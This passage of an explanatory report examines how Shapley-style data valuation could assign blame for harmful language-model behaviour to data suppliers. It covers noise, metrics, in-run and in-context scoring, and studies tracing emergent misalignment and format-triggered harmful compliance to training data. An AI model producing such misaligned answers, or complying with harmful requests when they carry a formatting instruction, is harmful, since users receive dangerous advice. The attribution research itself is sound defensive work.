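| Banzhaf | 0.016 points | 2 points |

The middle column favours the Banzhaf value, but it only covers an auditor who trains every pool exactly once. She could instead train the most heavily weighted pools several times. If she draws pools with probabilities equal to a rule's weights, and trains two new models for each draw, the training noise averages out equally fast under all three rules. For the Shapley value, this mostly means retraining on very small and very large pools, and the small ones take little compute. The Banzhaf value would still have one practical advantage, because each trained model can help to value every supplier.

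The safety margin also covers only pairs that differ by at least τ at every coalition size. Suppose A alone produces 30 points more harm than B alone, but the two have the same effect once any other supplier has joined. The Shapley gap is 30/14, or about 2.1 points, which is 14 times its typical error in the table. The Banzhaf gap is 30/8,192, or about 0.004 points, only a quarter of its typical error, so the Shapley ranking is much more stable in this case.

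### Is the Banzhaf value the most stable choice?

Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, challenged Wang and Jia's conclusion with a larger family of rules. A *weighted Banzhaf value* is a record's average contribution to coalitions that include each other record with probability w. At w = 0.5, every coalition is equally likely, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. At w = 1, all other records are always present, which gives leave-one-out, and at w = 0 each record is valued by what it does alone.

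In a comparison of rankings from ten seeds on 20 datasets, the ordinary Banzhaf value was the most stable member of the family on only one, a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes. On the other 19, the most stable w ranged from 0 to 0.85. On a dataset called gas, for example, the average correlation between seeds was 0.729 for the ordinary Banzhaf value and 0.959 at w = 0.05.

Li and Yu explain the variation with a simplified model of training noise. In this model, each record multiplies the variance of a pool's utility by σ<sub>22</sub> if it is present and by σ<sub>11</sub> if it is absent, and σ<sub>12</sub> describes how the two are related. Under a mild condition, the most stable semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

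$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_{11}-\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_{11}+\sigma_{22}-2\sigma_{12}}$$

If presence and absence are equally noisy, w* is 0.5, which agrees with Wang and Jia. If larger pools are noisier, w* falls below 0.5 and the rule relies more on smaller pools. When Li and Yu fitted the model to real training noise on two datasets of ten records, they got 0.526 and 0.534, so the ordinary Banzhaf value was close to the best choice for those datasets.

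Wang and Jia anticipated a similar objection. They argue that analysts usually can't work out the noise in advance. Even for a one-parameter linear regression with a random starting point, the errors follow a distribution with no convenient formula. An analyst would also need to know the noise for every coalition. A worst-case margin also covers software bugs and deliberate interference, but they concede it may be too cautious when the source of the noise is known.

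Li and Yu's results still favour the Banzhaf value over the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value's correlation between seeds was higher on all 20 datasets, ranging from 0.562 to 0.966, compared with 0.002 to 0.325 for the Shapley value. The two values again had different estimators, each using 400,000 utility evaluations. The models were trained for only one pass over their data, which probably made them noisier than fully trained models.

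A stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one. Listing suppliers alphabetically, for example, would give the same order with every seed. The most stable result in Li and Yu's comparison, a correlation of 0.997, came from w = 0, which ignores every interaction between records. They also tested how well each rule found mislabelled records, and the most stable rule was never the best.

### What more computing can fix

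When an auditor estimates Shapley values from sampled coalitions, sampling four times as many halves the sampling error. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the estimates correctly rank any two suppliers whose true values differ by more than 2ε. Wang and Jia prove that the number of models needed to estimate all Banzhaf values to a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants, because their estimator uses each model to estimate every participant's value.

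Sampling more coalitions doesn't remove error in the utilities. If the auditor trains each pool once and reuses the result whenever the pool comes up again, her estimates settle on values that depend on the seeds she used. Wang and Jia's analysis has a separate term for this error, which equals 2e if every utility is off by e, however many coalitions she samples. To reduce it, she has to retrain the same pools with new seeds and average the results, so that the utility becomes the expected rate of harm.

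In one experiment, Wang and Jia varied the number of training runs per pool and treated the average of 50 runs as close to the truth. The Banzhaf ranking was the most stable, and its advantage grew when fewer runs made the utilities noisier.

Using the same seed for every pool would make the calculation repeatable, but a different seed could change the ranking. Both kinds of error matter more when there are many suppliers, because Tamine and colleagues' approximation implies that the gaps between suppliers shrink as their number grows.

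The released model is a special case because the developer trained it only once. If that run was unusually harmful, the extra harm would be divided equally among all the suppliers. With 15 suppliers, an extra 15 points in the released model's rate would add one point to each supplier's Shapley value. The gap between any two suppliers would not change, because the gap formula leaves out pools that contain both, and the released model's pool contains every supplier. The ranking therefore describes what the suppliers' data tend to do in training, and cannot show whether chance made this model worse.

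### A different set of test questions

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares how training noise and test data affect a related ranking, which orders the columns of a table by their importance to a model's predictions. With the training and test data fixed, the order of 23% of column pairs was unstable across 50 seeds. This rose to 37% when the split between training and test data also varied. The paper attributes the increase to the test data, but a new split also changes the training data.

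For an auditor, the test data are the questions she asks the models. Since Shapley values are linear, the gap between two suppliers is the average of their gaps on the individual questions, and she can calculate its standard error from the spread of those gaps. If the gap averages 4 points and the gaps on individual questions have a standard deviation of 40 points, 100 questions give a standard error of 4 points, which is too large to settle the order. With 1,600 questions, the standard error falls to 1 point. The auditor can put the extra questions to the models she already has, so she doesn't have to train new ones.

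More questions reduce this error only if they come from the same source. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) kept a nearest-neighbour model's training data fixed and added small amounts of random noise to the features of the validation cases, the examples used to measure performance. On artificial data and six real datasets, including credit card defaults and newsgroup posts, the training records' Shapley values moved towards zero and fewer of them were positive.

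The noise shifted the values in a consistent direction because it changed which training records were nearest to each validation case. For cases near the boundary between two classes, positive and negative contributions tended to cancel out, which narrowed the range of values. For the other cases, the noise mainly reduced the number of records with positive values.

This is not itself a reversal between suppliers. Shen and colleagues did not group the records by supplier, and if every value shrank by the same proportion, the order would stay the same. A reversal could still occur when an auditor adds up the record values for each supplier. Suppose supplier A has 100 records worth 0.003 each and supplier B has 20 worth 0.01 each, so A's total is 0.30 and B's is 0.20. If every record's value fell by 0.002, A's total would drop to 0.10 and B's to 0.16, because A has more records.

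Shen and colleagues propose a correction that separates the validation cases near a boundary from the rest, rescales the values in each group to restore their original spread, and then adds a constant to restore the original share of positive values. This brought the distribution much closer to the one without noise. But the correction uses the spread and the share of positive values from the clean validation set, and an auditor who had that set could calculate the values from it directly.

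### A different measure of harm

Even unlimited training runs and test questions leave the auditor with a choice of what to measure. She could measure the share of answers that are dangerous, or the chance that a person who asks ten questions gets at least one dangerous answer. If each answer carries the same independent risk p, the second measure is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>. Both are reasonable, and they always agree on which of two models is more harmful. They can still disagree about suppliers:

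| Pool | Dangerous answers | At least one in ten answers dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18.3% |
| B | 6% | 46.1% |
| A and C | 40% | 99.4% |
| B and C | 30% | 97.2% |

With three suppliers, the Shapley gap between A and B is half the difference between the first two rows plus half the difference between the last two. A's Shapley value is 3 points higher than B's when measured by the share of dangerous answers, but about 13 points lower when measured by the risk over ten questions. That risk is already close to its maximum when C's data are in the pool, so A's greater effect there barely raises it.

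Diehl and Wilson identify this as a general problem with semivalues. Two measures that rank all models identically can produce different values for the data, and the choice of model gives the analyst no basis for picking one measure over the other. Leave-one-out is an exception because it compares A and B through a single pair of models, so its ranking stays the same under any measure that keeps the models in the same order. In the example, leave-one-out ranks A above B under both measures.

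Even switching between standard performance measures can change the ranking greatly. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, valued 100 training records from each of eight datasets, first by accuracy and then by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. They compared the two rankings with a correlation that is 1 when every pair of records is in the same order and −1 when every pair is reversed. For Shapley values, the correlation was 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset, but −0.19 on records of Titanic passengers and −0.47 on a credit dataset. If there were no ties, −0.47 means that almost three quarters of the pairs changed order.

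The Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on seven of the eight datasets, with correlations of 0.87 on the credit data and 0.94 on the Titanic data. It did worse on the Pol dataset, at 0.40 against the Shapley value's 0.67. Tamine and colleagues attribute the Titanic result to coalition size, because the two statistics behind most such measures agreed best on medium-sized coalitions, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight. Diehl and Wilson's tests showed no such advantage, so the benefit seems to depend on which measures one compares.

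Some choices are easier to check because they only change the weights in a sum. Tamine and colleagues give the example of a language model whose developer values both helpfulness and harmlessness. Because Shapley values are linear, an auditor can find the exact mixture at which two suppliers change places. If A leads by 6 points on dangerous medical advice and B leads by 3 on dangerous legal advice, and medical advice has a weight of ν, then A's lead is

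$$6\nu-3(1-\nu)=9\nu-3$$

A ranks higher if medical advice has more than a third of the weight, and B ranks higher if it has less.

Tamine and colleagues do this for a whole dataset by plotting each record as a point whose coordinates are its values under two basic measures. Each mixture of the measures corresponds to a direction, and the records rank by how far they lie in that direction. They then calculate how far the direction can turn, on average, before a given number of pairs of records change order. The ranking is as stable as possible if the points lie on a single line through the origin. Banzhaf values usually came closest to this. The calculation adds almost no computation to that needed to train the models.

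The measure used to calculate Shapley values can also determine whether they are useful. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) reports that choosing training data by Shapley values is sometimes no better than choosing at random when the measure is validation accuracy.

Small differences in values matter most near a cutoff. Diehl and Wilson considered dropping the lowest-ranked 10% of records and found that the choice of utility could determine whether 2% to 5% of all records were kept. In one test, they varied only the penalty for a false positive, from 1 to 1.5 times the credit for a true positive.

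They also show that a dishonest evaluator could exploit this freedom with little extra computation. Most of the computation goes into training the models, and the evaluator can score the same models under many measures and report the one that favours a chosen supplier. An honest auditor can also rescore the models under many measures to test her own result. When only the size of a penalty is in dispute, the gap between two suppliers changes linearly with the penalty, so a supplier that is ahead at both ends of the reasonable range is ahead everywhere in between.

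## Can Shapley shares be computed for a large language model?

The calculations so far assume that the auditor can train a model on any coalition of suppliers. Ten suppliers form 1,024 coalitions, each of which in principle requires a separate training run, and twenty form more than a million.

Computing Shapley shares for ten suppliers may be feasible for fine-tuning. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fine-tuning a nine-billion-parameter model 100 times on about 160,000 pairs of answers would take at least 2,600 hours on an A100, a common type of graphics processor (GPU), or at least 26 hours per run. If ten suppliers had provided equal parts of this data, the average coalition would hold half of it, and training once on each of the 1,024 coalitions would take about 13,300 GPU-hours. Training on each coalition several times to average out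 the effect of the seed would multiply this total.

Pretraining takes far more compute. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) needed about four days on one A100 to train GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. At that rate, 1,024 runs would take about 11 years on one GPU.

If the participants are records, exact calculation is impossible. A million records form 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> coalitions, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Sampling the orders in which records join doesn't help much, because a single order requires a million training runs. Yang and colleagues prove that any exact method must evaluate, at least once, every distinct subset that affects a value, so reusing trained models can only remove repeated work.

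The methods researchers have proposed for language models avoid retraining by replacing the utility function with one that takes less compute. This also changes what the scores mean, because a retrained Shapley value compares models trained with and without a supplier's data, while the substitute scores make a different comparison.

### Each training step as a small game

A developer trains a language model in many small steps. Each step uses a batch of records and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts a text. Wang and colleagues' method, In-Run Data Shapley, scores the records while this is happening:

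1. It treats each step as a separate game, with the records in the batch as the participants.
2. The utility of a subset of the batch is the amount by which the loss on a chosen validation text would fall if the step used only those records. In an audit, this text could be a harmful answer, since a lower loss makes the model more likely to produce it.
3. One step changes the parameters very little, so the method uses gradients to approximate the fall in loss. In the simplest version, each record contributes the same amount whatever else is in the batch, and that amount is its Shapley value for the step.
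4. It adds up each record's values from all the steps. The linearity axiom justifies this sum.

The first-order formula is

$$\varphi_z\approx\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,q)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z)$$

where z is the record, q is the validation text, B<sub>t</sub> is the batch at step t, w<sub>t</sub> is the model's parameters before that step, ℓ is the loss and η<sub>t</sub> is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The dot product is positive if learning from z also lowers the loss on q. Wang and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign, because they define utility as the change in loss, but they describe high values as helpful. Without the minus sign, a positive score means that the record made the validation text more likely.

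The same formula appeared in 2020 as a measure of a record's influence, under the name TracIn-Ideal. Shapley's averaging over join orders doesn't change the result, because a record contributes the same amount in every order. Wang and colleagues also derive a second-order formula that accounts for interactions between records in the same batch.

A model with a single parameter, w, shows the difference between the first-order and second-order formulas. Suppose w starts at 0, the loss on a harmful answer is (1 − w)²/2, and A and B have identical records, each of which raises w by 0.5. If both records are in one batch, w reaches 1 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0. Whichever record joins first lowers the loss by 0.375 and the other lowers it by 0.125, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. The second-order formula gives exactly this value, but the first-order formula gives 0.5, because it is calculated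 as if the loss kept falling at its initial rate. Real steps are much smaller, and if each record raised w by only 0.01, the first-order values would be about 1% too high.

### The order of training affects the scores

The second-order formula covers interactions within a step, but not between steps. Suppose A's and B's records are identical, but A's is in the first batch and B's is in the second. A's record lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125 and B's lowers it from 0.125 to 0, so A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.125. Shapley values computed by retraining would be 0.25 each. Unlike those values, in-run scores depend on the order in which the developer used the data.

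When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, the average scores moved towards zero as training went on. If every supplier has many records and the developer shuffles them, early and late positions should roughly balance out for each supplier. If the developer instead trained on one supplier's data before another's, the first supplier could receive more of the blame just because its data came first.

An in-run score therefore describes small changes to one actual run. At each step, it estimates what the update would have done with some of the batch missing and all earlier updates unchanged. Each step's calculation starts from parameters trained on the full data, so Wang and colleagues overstate what the total measures when they interpret it as the change in loss over a run that used only part of the data.

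The advantage is that the scores concern the model the developer actually trained, including the effects of its particular seed and batches.

### GPT-2 and the measured overhead

Calculating a separate gradient for every record would make training many times slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using quantities that training already produces. In a simple layer, a record's gradient is the product of two smaller vectors, the layer's input and an error signal. The dot product of two records' gradients therefore equals the dot product of their inputs multiplied by the dot product of their error signals, so the computer never has to build the full gradients.

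On one A100, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small at 76.2 records per second without scoring, 70.5 with first-order scores and 34.4 with second-order scores. First-order scoring without the shortcut reduced the speed to 4.2 records per second.

The validation text has to be available before training starts, which is a problem for an auditor who discovers a harmful behaviour after release. She could approximate the scores from copies of the model saved during training, but Wang and colleagues warn that the result can depend greatly on which copies she uses and that it is unclear how to choose them.

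Wang and colleagues tested the method on the Pile, a public text collection with 16 domains after copyrighted material is removed. For a passage of mathematics, research papers received a much larger share of the credit than their share of the data. General web pages had positive scores in the first few training steps, then negative scores, then scores close to zero. They suggest that these pages teach basic language early on and matter less once the model is learning specialised subjects.

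In another test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite three passages from the training data more and more freely. They used the rewritten texts as validation texts and checked where each original ranked, by Shapley share, among about 320,000 training records. The originals ranked first for a light paraphrase, about 32nd for a heavy one and about 142nd for a new text on a similar topic. In the last case, influence functions ranked them 292nd on average and a word-matching search about 20,900th. Finding the source of reworded text could be useful in an audit, because a model seldom repeats its sources word for word. But a high rank only means that learning from the original would help the model predict the new text. They did not test whether a model trained without the original would predict the new text less well.

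### The Adam version

Developers train most language models with Adam or a close variant. Adam, like plain gradient descent, is an *optimiser*, a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes. It tracks running averages of past gradients and takes larger steps, relative to the gradient, for parameters whose recent gradients have been small. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW, a variant of Adam, but calculated the scores with the formula for plain gradient descent.

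Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, adapted the formula in February 2026. The part of a record's score at step t that depends on the record is

$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,q)\cdot\frac{c_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,z)}{\sqrt{s_{t-1}}+\epsilon}$$

with the sign again reversed so that positive means more likely. Here s<sub>t−1</sub> is the running average of squared gradients, c<sub>t</sub> is a constant for the step, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division applies to each parameter separately. On GPT-2 Small, this kept 95.1% of normal training speed and used almost no extra memory.

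Ding and colleagues' full formula also adds a term for the gradients of earlier steps. This term is the same for every record in a batch, so it doesn't affect how those records rank. But an auditor who adds up scores by supplier would do better to leave it out, because a supplier with more records receives more of it, even for records from which the model learned nothing.

The plain formula, which ignores Adam, is only a rough guide to an Adam run, and its errors could reverse a close ranking. Within a single Adam run, Ding and colleagues measured what one Adam update with each record did to the loss. The plain formula's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with these measurements (elsewhere, the paper gives 0.74), compared with 0.999 for the Adam formula before they simplified it for speed. Their abstract gives a correlation of 0.11 with true contributions, but this seems to come from comparing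 scores from two separate runs, one with each optimiser.

They also estimated one set of Shapley values with each optimiser by retraining, and the correlation between the two sets was only 0.058. They conclude that a record's value depends on the optimiser. That is plausible, but Wang and Jia found almost no agreement between Shapley estimates even when only the seed changed. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is noise without comparing two sets of estimates from the same optimiser.

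The simplified formula generally agreed well with the full one (correlation 0.98), but the correlation was only 0.75 in the first ten steps. Wang and colleagues' results indicate that individual records tend to matter most in these early steps.

When Ding and colleagues repeated the paraphrase test on a smaller model with about 1,000 training records, the plain formula ranked the original 166th on average, even for a lightly edited copy. The Adam formula ranked it third or fourth. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the plain formula ranked the original first among 320,000 records in a model also trained with AdamW. The two experiments used different models and amounts of data, so the plain formula may work well in some settings and badly in others.

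### Transferring a record and removing it

In-run scores make it easy to study errors about ownership. Who supplied a record doesn't affect the training run, so correcting an ownership error only moves existing scores from one supplier's total to another's, as with faithful group values. The auditor can find the smallest reversing set by sorting the records, without training any models.

That set may be small. For a given validation text, Wang and colleagues found that most records scored close to zero and a few scored much higher. Reassigning one of these high-scoring records could be enough to reverse the blame. Adding up scores over many harmful answers might spread the blame over more records.

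Removing a record changes every later step of the run, so the effect of removal can differ from the record's in-run score. In the one-parameter example with separate batches, A's record scores 0.375. Without it, B's record would have lowered the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, so the final loss would have been only 0.125 higher, a third of the in-run score. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2025) defines a version of leave-one-out for a specific training run, because the effect of removing a record can depend on when the model saw it.

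### Prompts instead of training

In July 2026, Song and colleagues published First-Order In-Context Shapley, a method for auditing the data used to fine-tune language models. It places one record in the prompt as an example and measures how much this helps the model predict the answer in another record, without changing the model's parameters.

For each record i, they find the 15 records with the most similar questions. For each neighbour j, they calculate

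$$\Delta_{i,j}=\log P(y_i\mid x_j,y_j,x_i)-\log P(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where x is a question and y is its recorded answer. A positive number means that seeing j makes the model more likely to give i's answer. In a full Shapley calculation, the 15 neighbours would be the participants, and the utility would be the log-probability of i's answer with any subset of them in the prompt. Song and colleagues calculate only what each neighbour contributes when it comes first. This takes 16 evaluations of the model per record, but it misses combinations. If an answer became likely only after the model had seen two trigger records together, both would score zero.

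They compared this shortcut with Shapley values estimated from 20 random orders of the neighbours, using 200 records from HelpSteer2, a set of answers that people rated from 0 to 4. The average rank correlation was 0.66. Estimates from two halves of the random orders had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so the shortcut did almost as well as the noise in the estimates allowed. Values from KNN-Shapley, a method that needs less computation and predicts ratings from similar records, had no correlation with the estimated Shapley values.

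The audit gives each record two scores. The outgoing score is the record's average effect on the records that have it as a neighbour, and the incoming score is its neighbours' average effect on it. Song and colleagues adjust both for what is normal among similar records. Only the outgoing score, like a Shapley value, measures what a record contributes to others.

On HelpSteer2, they paired top-rated answers that had unusually low outgoing scores with similar answers that people had rated poorly. A language model judge found a real contradiction between the ratings in 18 of 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 in a random control group.

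They then audited HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 pairs of answers in which people had marked one answer as better. The judge found fault with the label in 32.4% of the records with the most unusual incoming scores, compared with 14.9% of random records. In one pair from the test data, a person who had been drinking asked about driving, and the answer marked as better suggested trying it out. The outgoing score, which is the one derived from the Shapley value, was no better than random selection at finding such errors.

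Finding a bad record also doesn't necessarily identify the cause of bad behaviour. After Song and colleagues trained a model on HH-RLHF, it preferred the answer marked as better in 71% of clean records but only 41% of those with confirmed errors. It disagreed with most of the wrong labels, presumably because it had learned from the many correct ones.

Scoring the whole dataset took 9.7 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 100.5 for a version of TracIn that uses three saved copies of the model. The model's own loss partway through training was slightly better at finding the errors and took about as much compute, but it is only available once training is under way.

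An in-context score describes how the model would respond to a different prompt. A developer could use it to spot suspicious records before fine-tuning. But it cannot show that a finished model gives dangerous advice because of a record it was trained on, since a record may affect the model differently in training than as an example in a prompt.

### Checks against retraining

Researchers have tested all three methods by removing data and training again:

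| Scores | Data removed | Result after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| In-run, plain formula | The 16% of Pile records with negative scores | GPT-2 reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps |
| In-run, Adam formula | The lowest-scoring 10% of 5,000 labelled film-review sentences | 88.8% accuracy, against 87.0% after random removal |
| In-context | About 5% of HH-RLHF pairs, those with the most unusual incoming scores | The model agreed with 68.8% of test labels, against 68.5% without removal |

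Some of the Pile records with negative scores were plainly useless, such as blank documents and strings of meaningless symbols. Removing records chosen by influence functions also sped up training, but slightly less.

The Adam experiment has the clearest control, because Ding and colleagues also removed the same number of records at random. But the advantage over random removal was small at some settings. When they removed 20% of the data, the average difference was equivalent to three of the 872 test sentences.

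Song and colleagues trained one model from scratch on each version of the data, and did not include a version with data removed at random. Correcting the labels the judge had found wrong and deleting the pairs it could not repair raised agreement to 69.0%.

These results suggest that the scores can pick out unhelpful data in bulk, but they don't show that the scores would rank suppliers correctly for a harmful behaviour. Removing thousands of records can improve a model even if many of their individual scores are wrong, and each test measured prediction quality rather than harmful behaviour.

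The closer comparisons tested each method only against Shapley values for its own game. Wang and colleagues compared their formulas with sampled Shapley values for one step of GPT-2's training, Ding and colleagues used single Adam updates, and Song and colleagues used prompts with more examples. Scores can match the Shapley values for a method's own game and still differ from those obtained by retraining. In the one-parameter example, the in-run scores were exact for each step but gave A three times as much blame as B.

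A more direct test would be to fine-tune a separate model on the data from each coalition of a few suppliers, measure how often each model gives dangerous answers, and compare the resulting Shapley ranking with the in-run totals. Four suppliers form only 16 coalitions. Testing a nine-billion-parameter model this way would take about 200 GPU-hours per seed, based on Song and colleagues' estimate of training compute.

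## How well can harmful behaviour be traced to particular training data?

Researchers have traced harmful behaviour in language models to training data, mostly with influence functions, activation probes or model judges. Apparently no one has yet done so by training a model on every coalition of suppliers and dividing the harm with the Shapley value. An *activation probe* is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait or behaviour, and a record scores highly if its activations lie in that direction. A *model judge* is another language model that reads and rates each record. After scoring the data, researchers usually run a retraining test.

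A supplier's share of Shapley blame depends on how the causes of harm are spread over the data. If a few records cause the harm, the share depends mainly on who supplied them. If many different records could each cause it, the share depends on which other suppliers also have such records. If different models learn the harmful behaviour from different records, an auditor can't apply one model's shares to another.

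### Wrong career advice

In September 2026, Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI reported how unevenly bad advice contributes to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, mostly on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out a pan of burning oil. A model judge rated each answer from 0 to 9, and answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned. Misaligned answers were very rare before fine-tuning and made up about 45% of answers afterwards.

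They used influence functions to estimate how much each example had contributed to the misaligned answers. Then they removed a fifth of the data, chosen in different ways, and trained 12 new models for each choice, one for every combination of four random initialisations and three orders of the data. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a model that rates how harmful a text is.

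| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | nearly 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

All the examples gave bad advice, but some were much more influential than others. One of the most influential told a person with a year's experience in digital marketing to avoid courses and post on social media at random. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but these qualities explained only part of their influence scores.

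Paulo and colleagues also divided the data into tenths by influence and trained on each separately. The most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points less. Between these two, misalignment mostly rose with influence, so the scores were informative across the whole dataset and not just at its extremes.

Training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. A selected 5% produced up to 60% misalignment, and a different selection produced only 20%. Training on 1% had little effect unless it was the most influential 1%, repeated until the model had trained for as many steps as usual.

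### What redundancy does to the shares

Suppose five suppliers had each provided a random fifth of the career advice. Any one supplier's data would be enough to produce a rate of about 45%. Removing any one supplier would change little, so leave-one-out would score all five close to zero. The Shapley value would give each about 9 points, because whichever supplier joins first adds all 45 points and each is equally likely to be first. These scores would be nearly equal, so the random seed could determine which supplier ranked first.

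Redundancy can also hide large differences in how much each supplier provided. Suppose A supplied 5,600 of the records and B the other 300 and, for simplicity, that any 300 records have the full effect and fewer have none. Either supplier's records alone then produce the full effect, so each supplier has a group Shapley value of 22.5 points. The faithful group Shapley value, which adds up the values of individual records, is 42.7 points for A and 2.3 for B.

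A small correction to the records can break the tie between the group values only in A's favour. If one of B's records really came from A, B's remaining 299 can't produce the behaviour alone, so A receives all 45 points. If the register had instead wrongly credited A with B's records, it would take 5,301 corrections to put B ahead. Real models don't switch this sharply. Still, since 1% of the advice was too little and 5% was enough, a small supplier's share could depend heavily on whether it provided 60 records or 300.

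A supplier of harmful data can even look protective. Suppose A holds the four fifths of the advice with the most influence and B holds the remaining fifth. Removing B raises the rate from 45% to nearly 55%, so B's leave-one-out score is about −10. B's Shapley value also counts what B's data do alone. If they produced a rate of *x*% by themselves, B's value would be

$$\tfrac12(x-0)+\tfrac12(45-55)=\frac{x-10}{2}$$

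which is positive if *x* is more than 10. Paulo and colleagues found that training only on low-influence examples still misaligned the model, and their least effective selection of 5% produced a rate of 20%. B would therefore probably receive some blame from the Shapley value, though less than an auditor might expect for 1,180 pieces of bad advice. Influence scores alone could not settle this, because they do not measure how different kinds of examples interact.

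### The same data in different models

Paulo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with Qwen and Llama models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters. All of them became more misaligned, but not from the same examples. For bad advice about cars, correlations between different models' rankings of the examples were mostly 0.3 to 0.6. For career and educational advice, some were negative. Rankings from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance in training explains only part of the disagreement.

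Retraining confirmed the difference. Removing data from OLMo's training changed the misalignment less when the data was chosen using another model's scores than when it was chosen using OLMo's own. Scores from models in the same family did not clearly agree more than scores from models in different families. If Shapley shares behave in the same way, an auditor could not reliably save computation by calculating them with a smaller or more convenient model.

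Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, found a similar difference with insecure code, which can also cause emergent misalignment. They collected harmful answers from each of two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then measured how closely the gradients of those answers matched the gradients of the insecure code and of 6,000 similar examples of secure code. A random insecure example matched more closely than a random secure one 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time with a Qwen model (chance would be 50%). Each model had its own set of harmful answers, which may account for some of the difference.

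### Cases where removal worked

The harm in these experiments came from data made harmful on purpose. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies a harmful behaviour that arose by accident. OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests before its developer trained it on preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better). Afterwards it still refused plain harmful requests, but it complied with many that included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

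Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, built a probe from 150 requests that the model had refused before this training and answered afterwards. The probe was the average difference in activations between the harmful answer and the refusal. The researchers then calculated the difference in activations between the two answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe. In many of the top pairs, the answer marked as better complied with an offensive request and the other refused.

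Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the two labels in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. The probe did better than a model judge or a gradient method at that number of pairs, but both did better than the probe when Goodfire removed the smallest number.

The researchers then tried to trace the harmful behaviour to whole sources, the 20 language models that had written the answers in the preference data. For each model, they calculated the percentage of its preferred answers that were in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair that contained an answer from the four models with the highest percentages. This reduced harmful answers by 84% but removed far more data. If all 20 models had written equally many answers, it would have removed about 37% of the pairs.

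This is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to naming suppliers, and the names depended on the method. Each of the four ranking methods the researchers tried picked out a different set of four models. Two of the methods used the same judge with different instructions, and removing the individual pairs they ranked highest had similar effects. Two rankings can therefore do about equally well in a retraining test and still assign blame to different sources.

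A source with only a few answers could also rank among the worst by percentage if most of them were bad. Its Shapley share would depend more on the total effect of its answers and on whether other sources had provided similar ones.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with influence functions to estimate which training records strengthen a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", whereas ordinary influence functions often select records that merely share the wording of a particular answer. Kowal and colleagues tested the method on datasets of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in mathematics, each an equal mix of harmful and harmless examples. On all four, Concept Influence separated the more harmful data better than ordinary influence functions did.

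In several cases, training on only the top 10% or 20% of the data made the model much more "evil" than training on all of it. With insecure code, the model scored about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected part. A model can therefore show very little harm even though some of its training data would have caused much more on its own.

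Simpler methods that only compare a record's activations with the trait direction were up to 20 times faster. They worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but could fail completely on the mathematical mistakes, which have no obvious connection to evil. Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on real conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the conversations raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the fastest method rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions as well as it did after training on the full dataset.

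### Behaviours that survive removal

Other behaviours have proved much harder to remove. In a 2026 study published on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee tried to trace seven behaviours that a language model shows after it learns to act as an assistant. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning politically left, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Most are harmless, but an auditor would trace a harmful behaviour the same way.

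Researchers fine-tuned an early version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 documents and scored the documents for each behaviour using influence functions, probes, a model judge and comparisons of activations. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained the model. Except for refusal, this rarely worked better than removing the same number of documents at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases less.

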